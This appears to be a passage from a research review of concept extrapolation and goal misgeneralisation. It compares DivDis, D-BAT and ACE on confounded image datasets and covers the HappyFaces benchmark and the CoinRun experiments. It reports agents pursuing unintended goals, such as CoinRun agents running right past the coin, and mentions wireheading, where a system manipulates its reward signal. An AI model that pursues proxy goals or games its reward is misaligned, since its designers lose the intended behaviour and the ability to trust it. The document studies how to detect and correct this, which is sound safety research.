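| Standard network trained on its own pool labels | 71.6% | 73.3% |
| Final network after co-training | 92.0% | 78.5% |

The third row is close to the control missing from the DivDis experiment. A standard network trained on its own labels for the balanced pool gained only 4.5 points, even though half of the images conflicted. BagNet fell from 69.4% to 64.9% because it mislabelled the exceptions by hair colour and then trained on those labels. Conflicting images helped little without a second source that labelled them differently.

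With the balanced pool, co-training helped most on the groups missing from the labelled data. The final network correctly classified 86.7% of non-blond women, compared with 47.1% for a standard network trained on its own labels. For blond men the figures were 79.4% and 55.6%, though the test set has only 180 of them and the margin of error is about five points.

Jain and colleagues then replaced the pool with 2,000 blond women and 2,000 non-blond men. The final network still beat standard training, but at 78.5% it was slightly worse than the edge network had been before it was trained on any pool. Removing colour still helped, but the further gain from co-training had depended on the exceptions in the original pool.

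They consider such exceptions likely in practice, since people can gather unlabelled data more broadly than labelled data, for example by scraping the web or recording what a system encounters in use. But they warn that exceptions may be rare or absent if the unlabelled data are heavily skewed. The Waterbirds-CC pool is a favourable case, since half its images are exceptions.

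## HappyFaces: recovering both the expression and the word

In 2022 Aligned AI, the company Armstrong had joined, released HappyFaces, a set of images for testing whether a learner can recover two confounded features. Each image shows a face, smiling or not, and the word HAPPY or SAD. In the labelled set, every smiling face appears with HAPPY and every non-smiling face with SAD. The announcement, *Benchmark for successful concept extrapolation/avoiding goal misgeneralization*, presents the task as a simple version of goal misgeneralisation, in which a system stays competent in a new setting but pursues a goal that matched the intended one only in training.

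The company's example is an AI system that prescribes medicine or rescues people and encounters a baby after training only with adults. Ideally, it would detect that its training doesn't determine what to do, identify the goals that fit everything it has seen, and have a person choose among them. HappyFaces replaces this system with an image classifier. The classifier retrains only once, on all the unlabelled images, and then needs a person to answer only one question.

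### Why neither answer is right

Suppose the classifier receives a non-smiling face with HAPPY written on it. Aligned AI expects that an ordinary neural network might answer "happy", because the word is more prominent than the expression. That answer is wrong if the designers wanted to recognise emotions. Armstrong used the same example on AXRP as a toy model of wireheading, in which a system gets its reward by manipulating the signal instead of achieving what the signal stands for.

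But the designers may have wanted a program that reads text, in which case "sad" is the wrong answer. The labelled images fit both purposes equally well.

The task is therefore to return both classifiers and let a person choose. If the person labels the image above "sad", the designers keep the expression classifier. Aligned AI distinguishes this from a system that flags an unfamiliar image and requests its label. The answer to such a request mainly provides one more labelled image. Here it also shows what the original labels meant, and so how to classify every other conflicting image.

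Aligned AI places the task between two familiar approaches. A Bayesian learner with a full prior would include both emotion and text as possible meanings of the labels before it saw any conflicting image. Standard training would produce one classifier and not revise it in response to an unlabelled image. A HappyFaces learner has to generate the second interpretation once the unlabelled images make it relevant. The company eventually wants a method that can do this from a single conflicting image, or even from one that the system only predicts it might encounter.

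### The scoring rule and its floor

The unlabelled pool contains all four combinations of face and word, and the experimenter varies its mix rate. The learner may use these images, but without any information about which combination each one shows. The validation set has equal numbers of each combination, so its mix rate is always 0.5. Aligned AI kept back a similar test set. One classifier is scored on the word and the other on the expression.

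Aligned AI warns that an algorithm can be right 75% of the time through mostly random behaviour, so only scores above 0.75 are meaningful. The figure follows from the makeup of the validation set, because a classifier that reads the word gets every word right but gets the expression right only on the half of the images where the two agree.

| The two classifiers | Word | Expression | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
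| Both go by the word | 100% | 50% | 75% |
| Both go by the expression | 50% | 100% | 75% |
| Both are right on agreeing images and guess on conflicting ones | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| One goes by the word, the other by the expression | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The same result holds for any two identical classifiers that get the agreeing images right. Let a be the share of conflicting images on which the first classifier follows the word, and b the share on which the second follows the expression. The agreeing images make up half the set, so the first classifier scores (1 + a)/2 on the word and the second scores (1 + b)/2 on the expression. The average is

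S = 1/2 + (a + b)/4

On a conflicting image, a classifier's answer matches either the word or the expression. If the two classifiers are identical, a and b therefore add up to 1 and S is 0.75, whatever rule they have learned. Even classifiers that differ in an unhelpful way score below 0.75 only if they make mistakes on agreeing images, provided that the scorer matches them to the features in whichever order gives the higher score. Reversing the order changes a + b to 2 − (a + b), and at least one of those sums is 1 or more.

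Under the formula, classifiers that average 0.9 and make no mistakes on agreeing images are right on only 80% of the conflicting ones.

### Two targets and three methods

Aligned AI set two targets. The first is the lowest mix rate in the unlabelled pool at which both classifiers get more than 90% of the test images right. The second is the average performance over mix rates from 0 to 30%, scaled so that perfect performance equals 1.

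Both targets favour methods that need few conflicting images. This makes sense for a system already in use, where conflicts are likely to be rare at first and an operator would want to know about them early.

The company compared three methods: DivDis, its own "extrapolate", and "extrapolate low data", a variant tuned for low mix rates. The best results were a score of 0.925 at a mix rate of 10% and an average of 0.903 over the whole range of mix rates. If 0.925 is the average for the two classifiers and they made no mistakes on agreeing images, they classified 85% of the conflicting images correctly. This is a strong result because 90% of the images in the pool were as confounded as the training set.

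The average of 0.903 is about 61% of the way from 0.75 to a perfect score. Part of the remaining gap is out of reach for any method, because at a mix rate of zero the pool is as confounded as the labelled set and a score above 0.75 would come from luck or inductive bias.

Aligned AI plotted DivDis on the same chart but stated figures only for the best results. The range of mix rates it chose also puts DivDis at a disadvantage, because the DivDis loss suits a mix rate of about 50% in a balanced pool like this one. The comparison tests the ability that interested the company, but it does not show which method works better when conflicts are common.

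DivDis, which Lee and colleagues had described in full, was the only one of the three that was public. Aligned AI listed "extrapolate" as "to be published", so other researchers could try to beat its score of 0.925 but could not reproduce it or find out how much the method had relied on settings chosen for these images.

### Holtman's four clusters

Koen Holtman, commenting on the announcement, doubted that the benchmark tested concept extrapolation. Aligned AI's definition of the term sounded to him like robustness to distributional change, a problem described in the 2016 paper *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*. But the HappyFaces task reminded him more of clustering, the sorting of unlabelled data into groups of similar items.

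He proposed sorting the unlabelled images into four clusters, then using the labelled images to find the two clusters that also occur in the training set, A ("happy") and B ("sad"). The other two, C and D, must be the conflicting combinations. The last step is to build one classifier that groups C with A and D with B, and another that groups C with B and D with A.

| Cluster | Face | Word | First classifier | Second classifier |
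|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | smiling | HAPPY | happy | happy |
| B | not smiling | SAD | sad | sad |
| C | smiling | SAD | happy | sad |
| D | not smiling | HAPPY | sad | happy |

The first classifier classifies images by expression and the second by word. The recipe works regardless of which leftover cluster is labelled C and which D, since swapping them only swaps the classifiers.

Holtman did not expect this to win, because the clustering step ignores the information about A and B in the labelled images. He suggested semi-supervised clustering, which uses some labelled examples to help find the groups. The labels would matter most at low mix rates. In a pool of 1,000 images with a mix rate of 10%, C and D might contain 50 images each. An algorithm that sorts the pool into four groups could easily miss them and divide the other 900 images by lighting or head angle. Labelled examples would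 steer it towards grouping by smiles and words instead.

Holtman's reading of the task as clustering fits the methods that came later. Daniels and colleagues trace ACE to self-training, in which a model learns from its own confident answers. Popular self-training methods assume that the members of a cluster share a class and that sparse regions separate the classes. Daniels and colleagues also count ACE, DivDis and D-BAT as forms of domain adaptation, which assumes access to unlabelled data from the new setting. The task isn't trivial even if it is clustering, but it depends heavily on that unlabelled data. A learner that had to extend a concept before seeing any of the new data would face a different problem.

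He added that if general clustering did badly on the benchmark, that might suggest a system needs more than two classifiers to prepare for every way its concepts could split. Armstrong made a related point on AXRP just before introducing double MNIST, saying that settling on two models reflects "a human judgment of what features are important". In HappyFaces the designers have already decided that there are two features to find.

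### Cropping the image

Another commenter, who wanted to run a hackathon with the images, asked how to stop participants from training one classifier on the lower part of the image, where the word is, and another on the upper part. The reply was to ask participants not to cheat, since splitting the image this way would use their own knowledge of what the features are.

Holtman agreed that this would be bad form in a benchmark meant to test a general ability. But if he were buying an alignment product from a start-up, he would prefer one that encoded a great deal of knowledge about its field, because using such knowledge is a normal part of safety engineering.

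Aligned AI agreed that companies should employ engineers who know the field. It said it had intended HappyFaces as a toy model of monitoring after deployment, in which software automatically detects and corrects model splintering. Such a tool would help the engineers when features that were correlated in training unexpectedly stopped being correlated. Holtman called this a good framing.

Cropping the image would defeat the purpose, because someone who knows where to cut already knows that the word and the face can conflict, and the tool is meant for cases where nobody has noticed. But the benchmark covers only part of that job. A monitoring tool would have to decide whether an odd image signals a split at all, while the HappyFaces learner is given that information. Cropping is possible because the word and the face lie largely in separate parts of the image, as the features do in dominoes.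 This may make them easier to separate than features that share the same pixels.

Another comment suggested that filtering the exceptions out of Waterbirds would give a test as challenging as HappyFaces and more natural. Lee and colleagues' Waterbirds-CC is such a set. HappyFaces still added something useful by scoring both features and varying the mix rate, since their experiments on Waterbirds-CC scored only the bird and used a pool with a mix rate of 0.5.

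### Little later use

HappyFaces has had little visible influence on later research. The clearest example is a French competition that opened in January 2023, EffiSciences' *Robustness to distribution changes and ambiguity* (2023). EffiSciences says the HappyFaces announcement inspired the organisers. They used faces from CelebA with the word "old" or "young" written over them. The labelled set had 20,000 images in which the word always matched the face. The unlabelled set had about 70,000 images, with the four combinations of word and face in equal proportions.

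The competition dropped the requirement to return two classifiers. Only accuracy on age counted, and teams could submit several sets of answers to the leaderboard to test different hypotheses. A team whose classifier read the word would score 50% and learn that it had the wrong feature, so leaderboard scores replaced the person who chooses between the two classifiers.

After training on part of the data, DivDis scored 64% on age, only 14 points higher than reading the word would score. It scored 97% on a practice set that used hair colour instead of age, which EffiSciences describe as much simpler to classify. The age set had the mix rate that suits DivDis, so a favourable mix was evidently not enough when the intended feature was hard to recognise. Training on more of the images might have raised the age score.

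The rules banned labelling images by hand and allowed pretrained models only if their training data came from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. One reader asked about hand-picking the parts of such a model that seemed to respond to faces and not to text, then training a classifier on those parts. This has the same problem as cropping, because the person would be supplying the distinction the learner was supposed to find.

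Aligned AI later worked with images of tanks. In *Concept extrapolation for hypothesis generation*, Leask, Armstrong and Gorman recreated an old and probably invented story about a Pentagon tank detector that had learned to recognise the weather. They trained a classifier on tanks photographed on bright days and forests without tanks on dark days. It used brightness to separate the training images perfectly, but failed on unlabelled images in which brightness and tanks were less strongly linked. Their algorithm then produced a second classifier. They write that comparing the two images on which the classifiers disagreed most was enough to see which classifier had found the tanks.

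In this demonstration, the person did not need to know about the brightness beforehand, because the disagreements revealed it. That is closer to the monitoring Aligned AI had described than HappyFaces was. But Leask and colleagues showed the results as rows of sample images and gave no accuracy figures. A reader who asked how the method worked was told that the details would be in a forthcoming paper.

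The 2025 paper on ACE does describe its method in full and notes that a patent is pending. Daniels and colleagues kept the mix rate and the practice of scoring both features, but they tested ACE on six datasets other than HappyFaces, so their results do not confirm the 0.925.

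## Experiments that vary the unlabelled data and the network

A score on a confounded test depends on the training method, the pool of unlabelled data and the network. Benoit et al. and Daniels et al. kept the confounded labels fixed and varied the rest. Their results can be used to estimate how much of a published score is due to the method.

### Changing the share of conflicting images

Benoit and colleagues trained LeNet, a small image network, on the dominoes of digits and vehicles. They varied the pool's mix rate between 0 and 1 and always tested on a set in which half the images conflicted. As their analysis of the two-dimensional problem predicts, D-BAT did best at a mix rate of 1, and both the ordinary and sequential versions of DivDis did best at 0.5. Accuracy was up to 30 percentage points lower at other rates. Every method's accuracy approached chance as the mix rate approached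 0, because the pool no longer contained anything that could separate the digit from the vehicle. Dominoes with clothing gave a similar pattern.

Benoit and colleagues tried several weights on disagreement and picked the best one for each pool using labelled images, half of them conflicting. Each method still did best at its own mix rate, even with these labels, which a real user would not have.

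They repeated the test at three mix rates on the version of CelebA where hair colour is the intended feature and gender is the spurious one. The figures are average accuracy on hair colour.

| Mix rate of the pool | D-BAT | Sequential DivDis |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 84.6% | 84.8% |
| 0.5 | 82.8% | 86.1% |
| 0 | 74.6% | 73.2% |

Each method again scored highest at the predicted rate, but the differences were much smaller than on the dominoes. D-BAT scored 1.8 points lower at DivDis's best rate than at its own, and DivDis scored 1.3 points lower at D-BAT's. At a mix rate of 1, which should favour D-BAT, the two were practically equal. With no conflicting images, D-BAT scored 8 points lower than at a rate of 0.5, and DivDis scored 13 points lower. On these photographs, having plenty of conflicting images mattered more than having exactly the right share. The test did not cover rates between 0 and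 0.5, where a system in use would probably start.

Daniels and colleagues compared ACE, DivDis and D-BAT at mix rates of 0.1, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1 on six completely confounded datasets: points on a plane, the two kinds of dominoes, and the filtered versions of Waterbirds, CelebA and MultiNLI. They trained each method three times on each dataset at each mix rate, giving 18 results per method at each rate. They scored each method by its gain over standard training in accuracy on both features.

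DivDis again peaked at a mix rate of 0.5 and D-BAT at 1. ACE needs an assumed lower bound on the mix rate, and Daniels and colleagues tried bounds of 0.1 and 0.5. With a bound of 0.1, ACE beat every other method at a true mix rate of 0.1, but its performance dropped as the mix rate rose. With a bound of 0.5, it beat every other method at mix rates of 0.5 and above but did poorly below that.

The batch size helps explain both failures. Each training batch on the image and text tasks had 64 unlabelled examples. With a bound of 0.1, ACE applies its loss to only six or seven of them, so if all 64 conflict, it leaves most of the useful examples unused. With a bound of 0.5, it selects 32. If the true mix rate is 0.1, an average batch contains about six conflicting examples, so the other 26 selected examples are agreeing ones, and each of those 26 gets a pseudo-label that is wrong for one of the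 two heads.

The bound mattered less for learning the intended feature alone. On the filtered Waterbirds, CelebA and MultiNLI tasks, ACE with a bound of 0.5 had roughly the best worst-group accuracy at every mix rate, including rates below the bound. A designer who only wants a good bird classifier may therefore do well even with a poor guess at the bound, but learning both concepts requires a better guess.

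ACE's performance also depends on whether the two kinds of conflict are equally common. Separate rankings worked better on the balanced datasets and a combined ranking on the unbalanced ones. Daniels and colleagues found that this choice had a significant effect. In their main comparison they used the version suited to each dataset, so ACE's results relied partly on knowledge of how the pool was balanced.

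### Changing the network

Benoit and colleagues next kept the pool fixed and changed the network. They used a convolutional network, ResNet-50, and a vision transformer, ViT-B/16. Some networks started from random weights, and the rest started from weights pretrained on ImageNet, either with its labels or by a self-supervised method, which needs no labels.

The experiments tested ten combinations on Waterbirds-CC and on Office-Home, which contains 65 kinds of everyday object in four styles of image. For Office-Home, the networks were trained on product photographs and clip art and tested on ordinary photographs. Office-Home has no deliberately added second feature, so it tests a change of style rather than complete confounding. The table shows six of the ten combinations, with worst-group accuracy for Waterbirds-CC and average accuracy for Office-Home. The D-BAT figures are for its second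 model, and the DivDis figures are for the better of its two heads.

| Network and pretraining | Waterbirds-CC: standard | D-BAT | DivDis | Office-Home: standard | D-BAT | DivDis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, none | 8.6% | 15.0% | 25.0% | 10.4% | 9.5% | 7.0% |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet labels | 30.1% | 67.7% | 70.5% | 58.3% | 58.2% | 55.9% |
| ResNet-50, MoCo-v2 (self-supervised) | 35.6% | 36.1% | 49.4% | 25.2% | 27.1% | 28.3% |
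| Transformer, ImageNet labels | 33.1% | 57.2% | 22.7% | 75.9% | 79.2% | 70.7% |
| Transformer, MAE (self-supervised) | 11.9% | 55.5% | 38.9% | 61.2% | 61.9% | 47.9% |
| Transformer, DINO (self-supervised) | 9.2% | 47.6% | 11.2% | 55.5% | 61.6% | 10.3% |

With the second-best network instead of the best, D-BAT scored 10.5 points lower on Waterbirds-CC and 17.3 points lower on Office-Home. DivDis scored 21.1 and 14.8 points lower. ResNet-50 with ImageNet labels was the best network on Waterbirds-CC for both methods, and the transformer with ImageNet labels was the best on Office-Home.

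A designer can't reliably choose the best network by its ImageNet accuracy. The MAE transformer had the highest ImageNet accuracy after fine-tuning, but it trailed the best network by 12 to 32 points in the four comparisons. The DINO transformer ranked third on ImageNet and nearly failed with DivDis on both tasks, although it did much better with D-BAT. The best network therefore depends on the method as well as the task.

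These comparisons need some caution because worst-group accuracy varies a lot between runs. Each figure is an average of three runs, and the standard deviation for DivDis with MoCo-v2 on Waterbirds-CC was 10.3 points, half the gap between MoCo-v2 and the best network. This variation is too small to explain the differences between the top and bottom of the table.

In separate runs on Waterbirds, Benoit and colleagues used the agreement score described earlier to measure how readily networks learn the patterns that DivDis finds. The score was 0.91 for a ResNet-50 that started from random weights and 0.86 for a pretrained one, so in both cases DivDis had found patterns that the network learns readily. Worst-group accuracy was 28.9% without pretraining and 81.3% with it. Pretraining made the candidates' answers much more likely to depend on the bird, even though it did not raise the agreement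 score.

### Adding more candidates

If the network's biases lead to the wrong pair of classifiers, training a larger set might produce the right one. Benoit and colleagues tested this by increasing the number of candidates from two to five, using the second-best network for each method and task. An oracle picked the best candidate.

D-BAT's best score on Waterbirds-CC stayed at 57.1%, because the third, fourth and fifth models each scored about 45%. DivDis fell from 49.4% with two heads to 48.4% with five. On Office-Home, D-BAT gained less than a point and DivDis lost almost three points. None of these changes brought either method close to the best network.

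A third D-BAT model can add only a limited amount on a yes-or-no task. Wherever the first two models give opposite answers, the third must agree with one of them, so it cannot satisfy a loss that requires disagreement with both. When Benoit and colleagues trained DivDis with up to 64 heads, worst-group accuracy fell. The loss averages over all pairs of heads, of which there are 2,016 with 64 heads, so two nearly identical heads barely affect it. Benoit and colleagues suspect that penalising the most similar pair would work better.

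More heads can help when there are more features to find, as Lee and colleagues saw with the collages of four images. On the two-dimensional problem, they trained 20 linear heads, which together spread across the whole range of lines that fit the labels. Twenty heads would cover a much smaller part of the possibilities for photographs, because classifiers of photographs can vary in far more directions than the single one available to those lines.

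### Changing the pool and the network together

The best network can also depend on the unlabelled data. Benoit and colleagues built a case in which changing only that data reversed the ranking of two architectures. The intended labelling was again a split of the CIFAR-10 classes into two groups of five.

They then took two other labellings of the same images, which earlier work had found by searching for patterns that a given network learns readily. One suited a plain feedforward network and the other ResNet-18, a smaller relative of ResNet-50. Both networks learned these patterns more easily than the intended labelling. The training set consisted of about 12,000 images on which all three labellings agreed, so each network could fit the labels using the pattern that suited it.

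There were two pools of about 24,000 images. In the first, the plain network's favourite labelling was wrong on every image, while ResNet-18's was right on half of them. In the second pool, the two were the other way round. D-BAT then trained two models of each architecture on each pool, with these results for the intended labelling:

| Pool | Plain network | ResNet-18 |
|---|---|---|
| Plain network's favourite always wrong | 89.2% | 56.7% |
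| ResNet-18's favourite always wrong | 55.4% | 77.0% |

On the first pool, the plain network's first model follows the labelling it tends to learn and gets every image wrong. D-BAT pushes the second model to give the opposite answers, which are correct. ResNet-18's first model follows a labelling that is right on half of the pool. A second model that gave the opposite answers everywhere would correct those errors but get the other half wrong, so it would also score 50%. On the second pool, the plain network's first model is right on half of the images, and ResNet-18's is wrong on all of them.

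The example also shows that the mix rate doesn't fully describe a pool. In both pools, at least two labellings disagree on every image, so both have a mix rate of 1 under the definition of Daniels and colleagues. That rate is nominally ideal for D-BAT, yet each network failed on one of the pools. The important quantity for D-BAT is how often the intended feature conflicts with the feature the first model learned, and a designer might not know what that feature is.

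Scores in the same row come from the same test images, but scores in the same column come from different ones, because Benoit and colleagues drew each test set from the same distribution as its pool. The fall from 89.2% to 55.4% therefore reflects different test images as well as different training. Different test images cannot explain the reversal within the rows.

The result was milder for a second pair of architectures. On the pool built for a vision transformer, the transformer scored 76.4% and ResNet-18 scored 58.1%. On the other pool, the transformer scored 68.1% and ResNet-18 scored 79.0%. The transformer's score fell by only about 8 points between pools and was well above chance on both.

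Benoit and colleagues compare their construction to an adversarial attack, because they designed the pools using full knowledge of what each network tends to learn. They also relabelled some images to strengthen those tendencies. The experiment shows that a reversal is possible, but not how often one would occur in data nobody had arranged. They ran it only with D-BAT, because DivDis trains its heads together and so has no first model to steer.

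### When the labelled data contain exceptions

A designer usually can't be sure that a correlation is complete, so a useful method should also work when it is incomplete. Daniels and colleagues tested this on ordinary Waterbirds, where the background doesn't match the bird in 5% of the training images. They trained both heads on the bird labels.

| Method | Bird | Background | Bird, worst group |
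|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 84.7% | 63.1% | 51.1% |
| D-BAT | 60.2% | 68.7% | 33.1% |
| DivDis | 91.0% | 72.9% | 67.7% |
| ACE, bound of 0.1 | 88.9% | 74.0% | 53.9% |
| ACE, bound of 0.5 | 92.8% | 90.7% | 70.9% |

ACE with the higher bound and DivDis had similar worst-group accuracy, given that DivDis varied by about 8 points between runs. ACE did much worse with the lower bound of 10%, with worst-group accuracy less than 3 points above standard training. That bound was correct, because far more than 10% of the images in the pool were conflicting, but it was too low to help much.

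In a second version of the experiment, one head trained on bird labels and the other on background labels. D-BAT improved most, to 89.6% on the bird and 91.8% on the background. Daniels and colleagues think its first model learned a cleaner background concept from the separate labels, which gave the second model something clearer to disagree with. This remedy works only if the training set contains exceptions, because under complete confounding the two sets of labels would be identical.

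D-BAT's poor score in the table conflicts with the 88.7% that its inventors, Pagliardini and colleagues, reported on ordinary Waterbirds, where standard training scored 86.0%. They gave disagreement a weight of 0.0001 and trained for 300 passes through the data. Daniels and colleagues used a weight of 0.15, 1,500 times as large, and a total of five passes divided between the two models. The short training gave all the methods a similar amount of training, but it may have suited D-BAT least. The weights differ because the two groups chose their settings in different ways.

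### Choosing settings without the answers

Pagliardini and colleagues chose D-BAT's weight by measuring the method's accuracy on labelled validation images, half of which conflicted. With those labels, they could see which settings produce a bird classifier. In a real case of complete confounding, the designer either has no such labels or could use them for training. A score obtained by tuning on such labels shows what a method can do with good settings, but not whether a user could find those settings.

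Lee and colleagues recommended choosing DivDis's settings by accuracy on held-out source images. Under complete confounding, this accuracy can rule out settings so extreme that the heads no longer fit the labels, but it can't distinguish two heads that both follow the background from a pair in which one follows the bird and the other the background.

This matters because the possible settings vary widely. Lee and colleagues used a disagreement weight of 10 on most of their confounded tasks and 1,000 on MultiNLI-CC. Daniels and colleagues ended up with DivDis weights between 1 and 6 on five datasets and 64 on MultiNLI.

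Daniels and colleagues chose settings by total validation loss, which adds the loss on held-out labelled data to the disagreement loss on held-out unlabelled data. Suppose both ACE heads follow the background and assign their answers a probability of 0.99. On an image selected for disagreement, one head matches its pseudo-label and the other contradicts it, so the loss is −log 0.99 − log 0.01, or about 4.62. If the heads have separated the features and those features conflict in the image, the loss is −2 log 0.99, or about 0.02. The total can therefore distinguish these two pairs of heads, which source accuracy cannot do, and it needs no labels from the new data.

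For ACE, total validation loss was almost perfectly correlated with test accuracy across the five image and text datasets. For DivDis and D-BAT, it predicted test accuracy well only when the mix rate suited the method. This is because a loss that favours the wrong pair of classifiers during training will also favour that pair when used to choose settings.

Loss on the source alone is a poor guide for DivDis, as noted earlier, and it was misleading for ACE, whose models tended to do worse on the test when they fitted the held-out source labels better. For D-BAT, lower source loss went with lower test error, probably because too much disagreement makes its second model contradict the training labels. Daniels and colleagues used source loss to decide when to stop training D-BAT but still used total loss to set its weight. Total loss counts disagreement at full strength, which may have led them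 to the much larger weight. Their comparison is fair in that no method gets labels from the new data, but it disadvantages D-BAT, whose loss is less suitable for choosing settings.

Total loss also can't detect heads that disagree for an irrelevant reason, such as brightness. The near-perfect correlation shows that such disagreement was rare in the datasets tested, where the experimenters deliberately included two clear features.

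The comparison of mix rates used bounds fixed in advance. When Daniels and colleagues instead inferred the bound from validation loss, the loss gave a very strong signal on the dominoes and a moderate one on Waterbirds and CelebA. They took the highest bound whose estimated loss fell within the lowest 20% of the range. They chose this 20% threshold using oracle information and call it ad hoc. No test has yet shown that it works on a dataset that was not used to choose it.

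They also used test labels to match heads to features, but this is less of a problem. If the heads are identical, both possible matches give the same total, so matching cannot make them look diverse. If the heads have separated the features cleanly, one labelled conflicting image is enough to find the right match. Using the test labels overstates a method's performance mainly when both heads follow a mixture of features, because matching with only a few labels might then give the wrong match.

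In the table of networks, Benoit and colleagues report only D-BAT's second model, which avoids choosing a candidate by its test score. But this assumes that the first model has learned the spurious feature, which is true for Waterbirds-CC and may be false elsewhere.

### How much of a score belongs to the method

The two ResNet-50 rows in the table of networks show roughly how much pretraining and DivDis contribute on Waterbirds-CC, separately and together. With random starting weights and standard training, worst-group accuracy was 8.6%. Pretraining alone added 21.5 points, and DivDis alone added 16.4. Together they added 61.9, which is 24 points more than the sum of the separate gains. DivDis therefore added 40 points when the network was pretrained, compared with 16 when it started from random weights.

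With the transformer trained on ImageNet labels, DivDis scored 10 points below standard training, while D-BAT scored 24 points above it. On Office-Home, the score depended almost entirely on the network. Standard training ranged from 5.1% to 75.9% across the ten networks, while D-BAT never added more than about 6 points, and DivDis did worse than standard training on seven of the ten. Pagliardini and colleagues had also found that D-BAT helped little on Office-Home, where it scored 51.1% with a ResNet-18, compared with 50.4% for standard training.

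The contribution of the unlabelled pool is harder to isolate, because these methods need conflicting images to work. On CelebA, raising the mix rate from 0 to 0.5 improved sequential DivDis by 13 points. On the dominoes, the choice of mix rate changed results by up to 30 points, about as much as the difference between a poor network and a good one on Waterbirds-CC.

Smaller choices also affect the result. Lee and colleagues reported 82.4% for DivDis on Waterbirds-CC, while Benoit and colleagues got 70.5% with the same architecture and type of pretraining. The second group turned off the random image alterations that DivDis normally uses in training and used a different build of the dataset. That 12-point difference is larger than the drop in D-BAT's score on the same task when it used the second-best network instead of the best.

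Benoit and colleagues suggest combining several disagreement losses according to an estimate of the pool's mix rate, and building the candidates from different architectures with different pretraining. Varying the networks in this way would make the result depend less on any one network's biases. It would also give the candidates a source of diversity outside the pool, much as the edge and texture networks of Jain and colleagues did.

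## CoinRun: the coin or the right-hand wall

HappyFaces used an image classifier to stand in for a system that acts, but in CoinRun, a simple platform game, the learner itself acts. A character starts at the left of each level and has to run and jump past monsters and other hazards to reach a gold coin. A program generates the levels, so memorising a sequence of moves doesn't help. The learner, called an agent, trains by reinforcement learning, trying actions and gradually favouring those that lead to reward. Only the coin gives a reward, and touching it ends the level.

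Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, turned the game into a completely confounded test. In every training level, the coin was at the right-hand end, next to a wall, so "get the coin" and "go right" earned the same reward. For the test, they moved the coin to a random reachable place. The agent still avoided the hazards, but it generally ran past the coin to the end of the level. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* still uses this experiment as its example of goal misgeneralisation.

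A low score alone would not show that an agent has the wrong goal, because an agent that dies at the first monster also misses the coin. Langosco and colleagues therefore compare how likely it is that a run came from an agent pursuing some goal with how likely it is that it came from a "device", a rule for choosing actions that nobody has optimised for anything. They calculated these probabilities in a small grid where any open square could be the goal. A run that headed for the goal's old position was about 8 million times as likely to have come from a goal-directed agent as from a device. When a run got stuck because its starting point had changed, the probability that it was goal-directed was only 7%. The calculation becomes impractical in larger environments, so for CoinRun they inferred the goal from further experiments.

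### Right, the wall or the coin

An agent that runs to the end of the level could have learned to move right or to look for a wall. Langosco and colleagues tested which by making the end wall permeable. The agent reached the wall 114 times, and each time it went through and kept going right.

The training method uses an actor, which chooses the moves, and a critic, which estimates how much reward will follow. In a typical run, the critic's estimate was highest when the character was just left of the wall. Across 950 images from different parts of the levels, the presence of the coin made no discernible difference to the estimate. So the actor had learned "move right" and the critic had learned something closer to "be at the wall", although both trained on a reward for the coin. That makes three features, and designers who assumed there were only two would have missed one.

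A readable policy (the rule that maps situations to actions) might reveal such a mistake before anyone moves the coin. *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (2026) describes an agent whose policy is a decision tree. In its training grid, the goal was always in the top right corner and the lava never moved. The tree showed that the agent had not learned the general task, and tests that moved the goal or the lava confirmed this. However, the agent got stuck in those tests, which by Langosco and colleagues' definition looks more like a loss of capability than competent pursuit of a wrong goal. A tree that worked from CoinRun's screen images would also be much harder to read.

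### How many displaced coins are enough

Langosco and colleagues then put the coin in a random place in some of the training levels. Changing just 2% of the levels made the agent miss the coin far less often, and changing more of them helped further. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that moving the coin only a short way can also be enough. When the coin appeared anywhere in the rightmost 20% of each training level, the agent learned to find it anywhere in the test levels.

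Some coins lie on the agent's path, so even an agent that ignores coins collects a few. To allow for this, Langosco and colleagues calculated how often an agent would miss an invisible coin. The agent trained without displaced coins missed real coins less often than that, so it may not have ignored them completely.

In a second game, a mouse searches a maze for cheese, which in training was always in the upper right corner. When the researchers instead let the cheese appear anywhere in a small region around that corner during training, the mouse still tended to go to the corner in the test. This stopped only when the region was quite large, so the two per cent figure does not hold generally, even among simple games.

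### Aligned AI's experiment

In *CoinRun*, Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) tried to find the right goal without any rewards from levels with displaced coins. Their agent used ACE, Aligned AI's Algorithm for Concept Extrapolation, to produce two candidate reward functions, or rules for scoring situations in the game. This applies diversification to rewards instead of labels, and they knew of no earlier attempt to use it in reinforcement learning.

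They first trained a standard agent for 200 million time steps on 100,000 levels with the coin at the right. The ACE agent also began with levels of this kind, which supplied examples of rewarded and unrewarded situations. Each example consisted of the two most recent frames and a grey bar whose shade indicated the action. They used two frames because the character has momentum.

The ACE agent then explored 50 levels with displaced coins, moving mainly to the right. It received no reward information and saved the first 50 time steps of each level, at most 2,500 in total. ACE compared these steps with the original examples and produced its two candidates. One gave high scores for reaching the right-hand end, and the other for getting the coin.

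A person then looks at a high-scoring image for each candidate and picks the one that shows success. With the coin candidate selected, the agent trained for another 100,000 time steps on levels with displaced coins, using that candidate's scores as its reward. A "prudent" version skipped the human choice and maximised the average of the two candidates' scores.

Armstrong and colleagues tested the agents on 50,000 levels with displaced coins. Their baseline policy chose at random among moving right, jumping right, and moving down and right.

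| Agent | Levels in which it got the coin | Points above the baseline | Gain relative to the standard agent's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random rightward policy | 55.50% | 0 | 0 |
| Standard agent | 59.13% | 3.63 | 1 |
| Prudent agent | 65.42% | 9.92 | 2.7 |
| ACE agent | 71.70% | 16.20 | 4.5 |

The "more than four-fold improvement" that Armstrong and colleagues report is the last figure in the table. It is the ACE agent's gain over the baseline (16.20) divided by the standard agent's gain (3.63). The ACE agent got the coin in only 1.21 times as many levels as the standard agent. It missed 28.30% of coins, compared with 40.87% for the standard agent, a reduction of about 31%.

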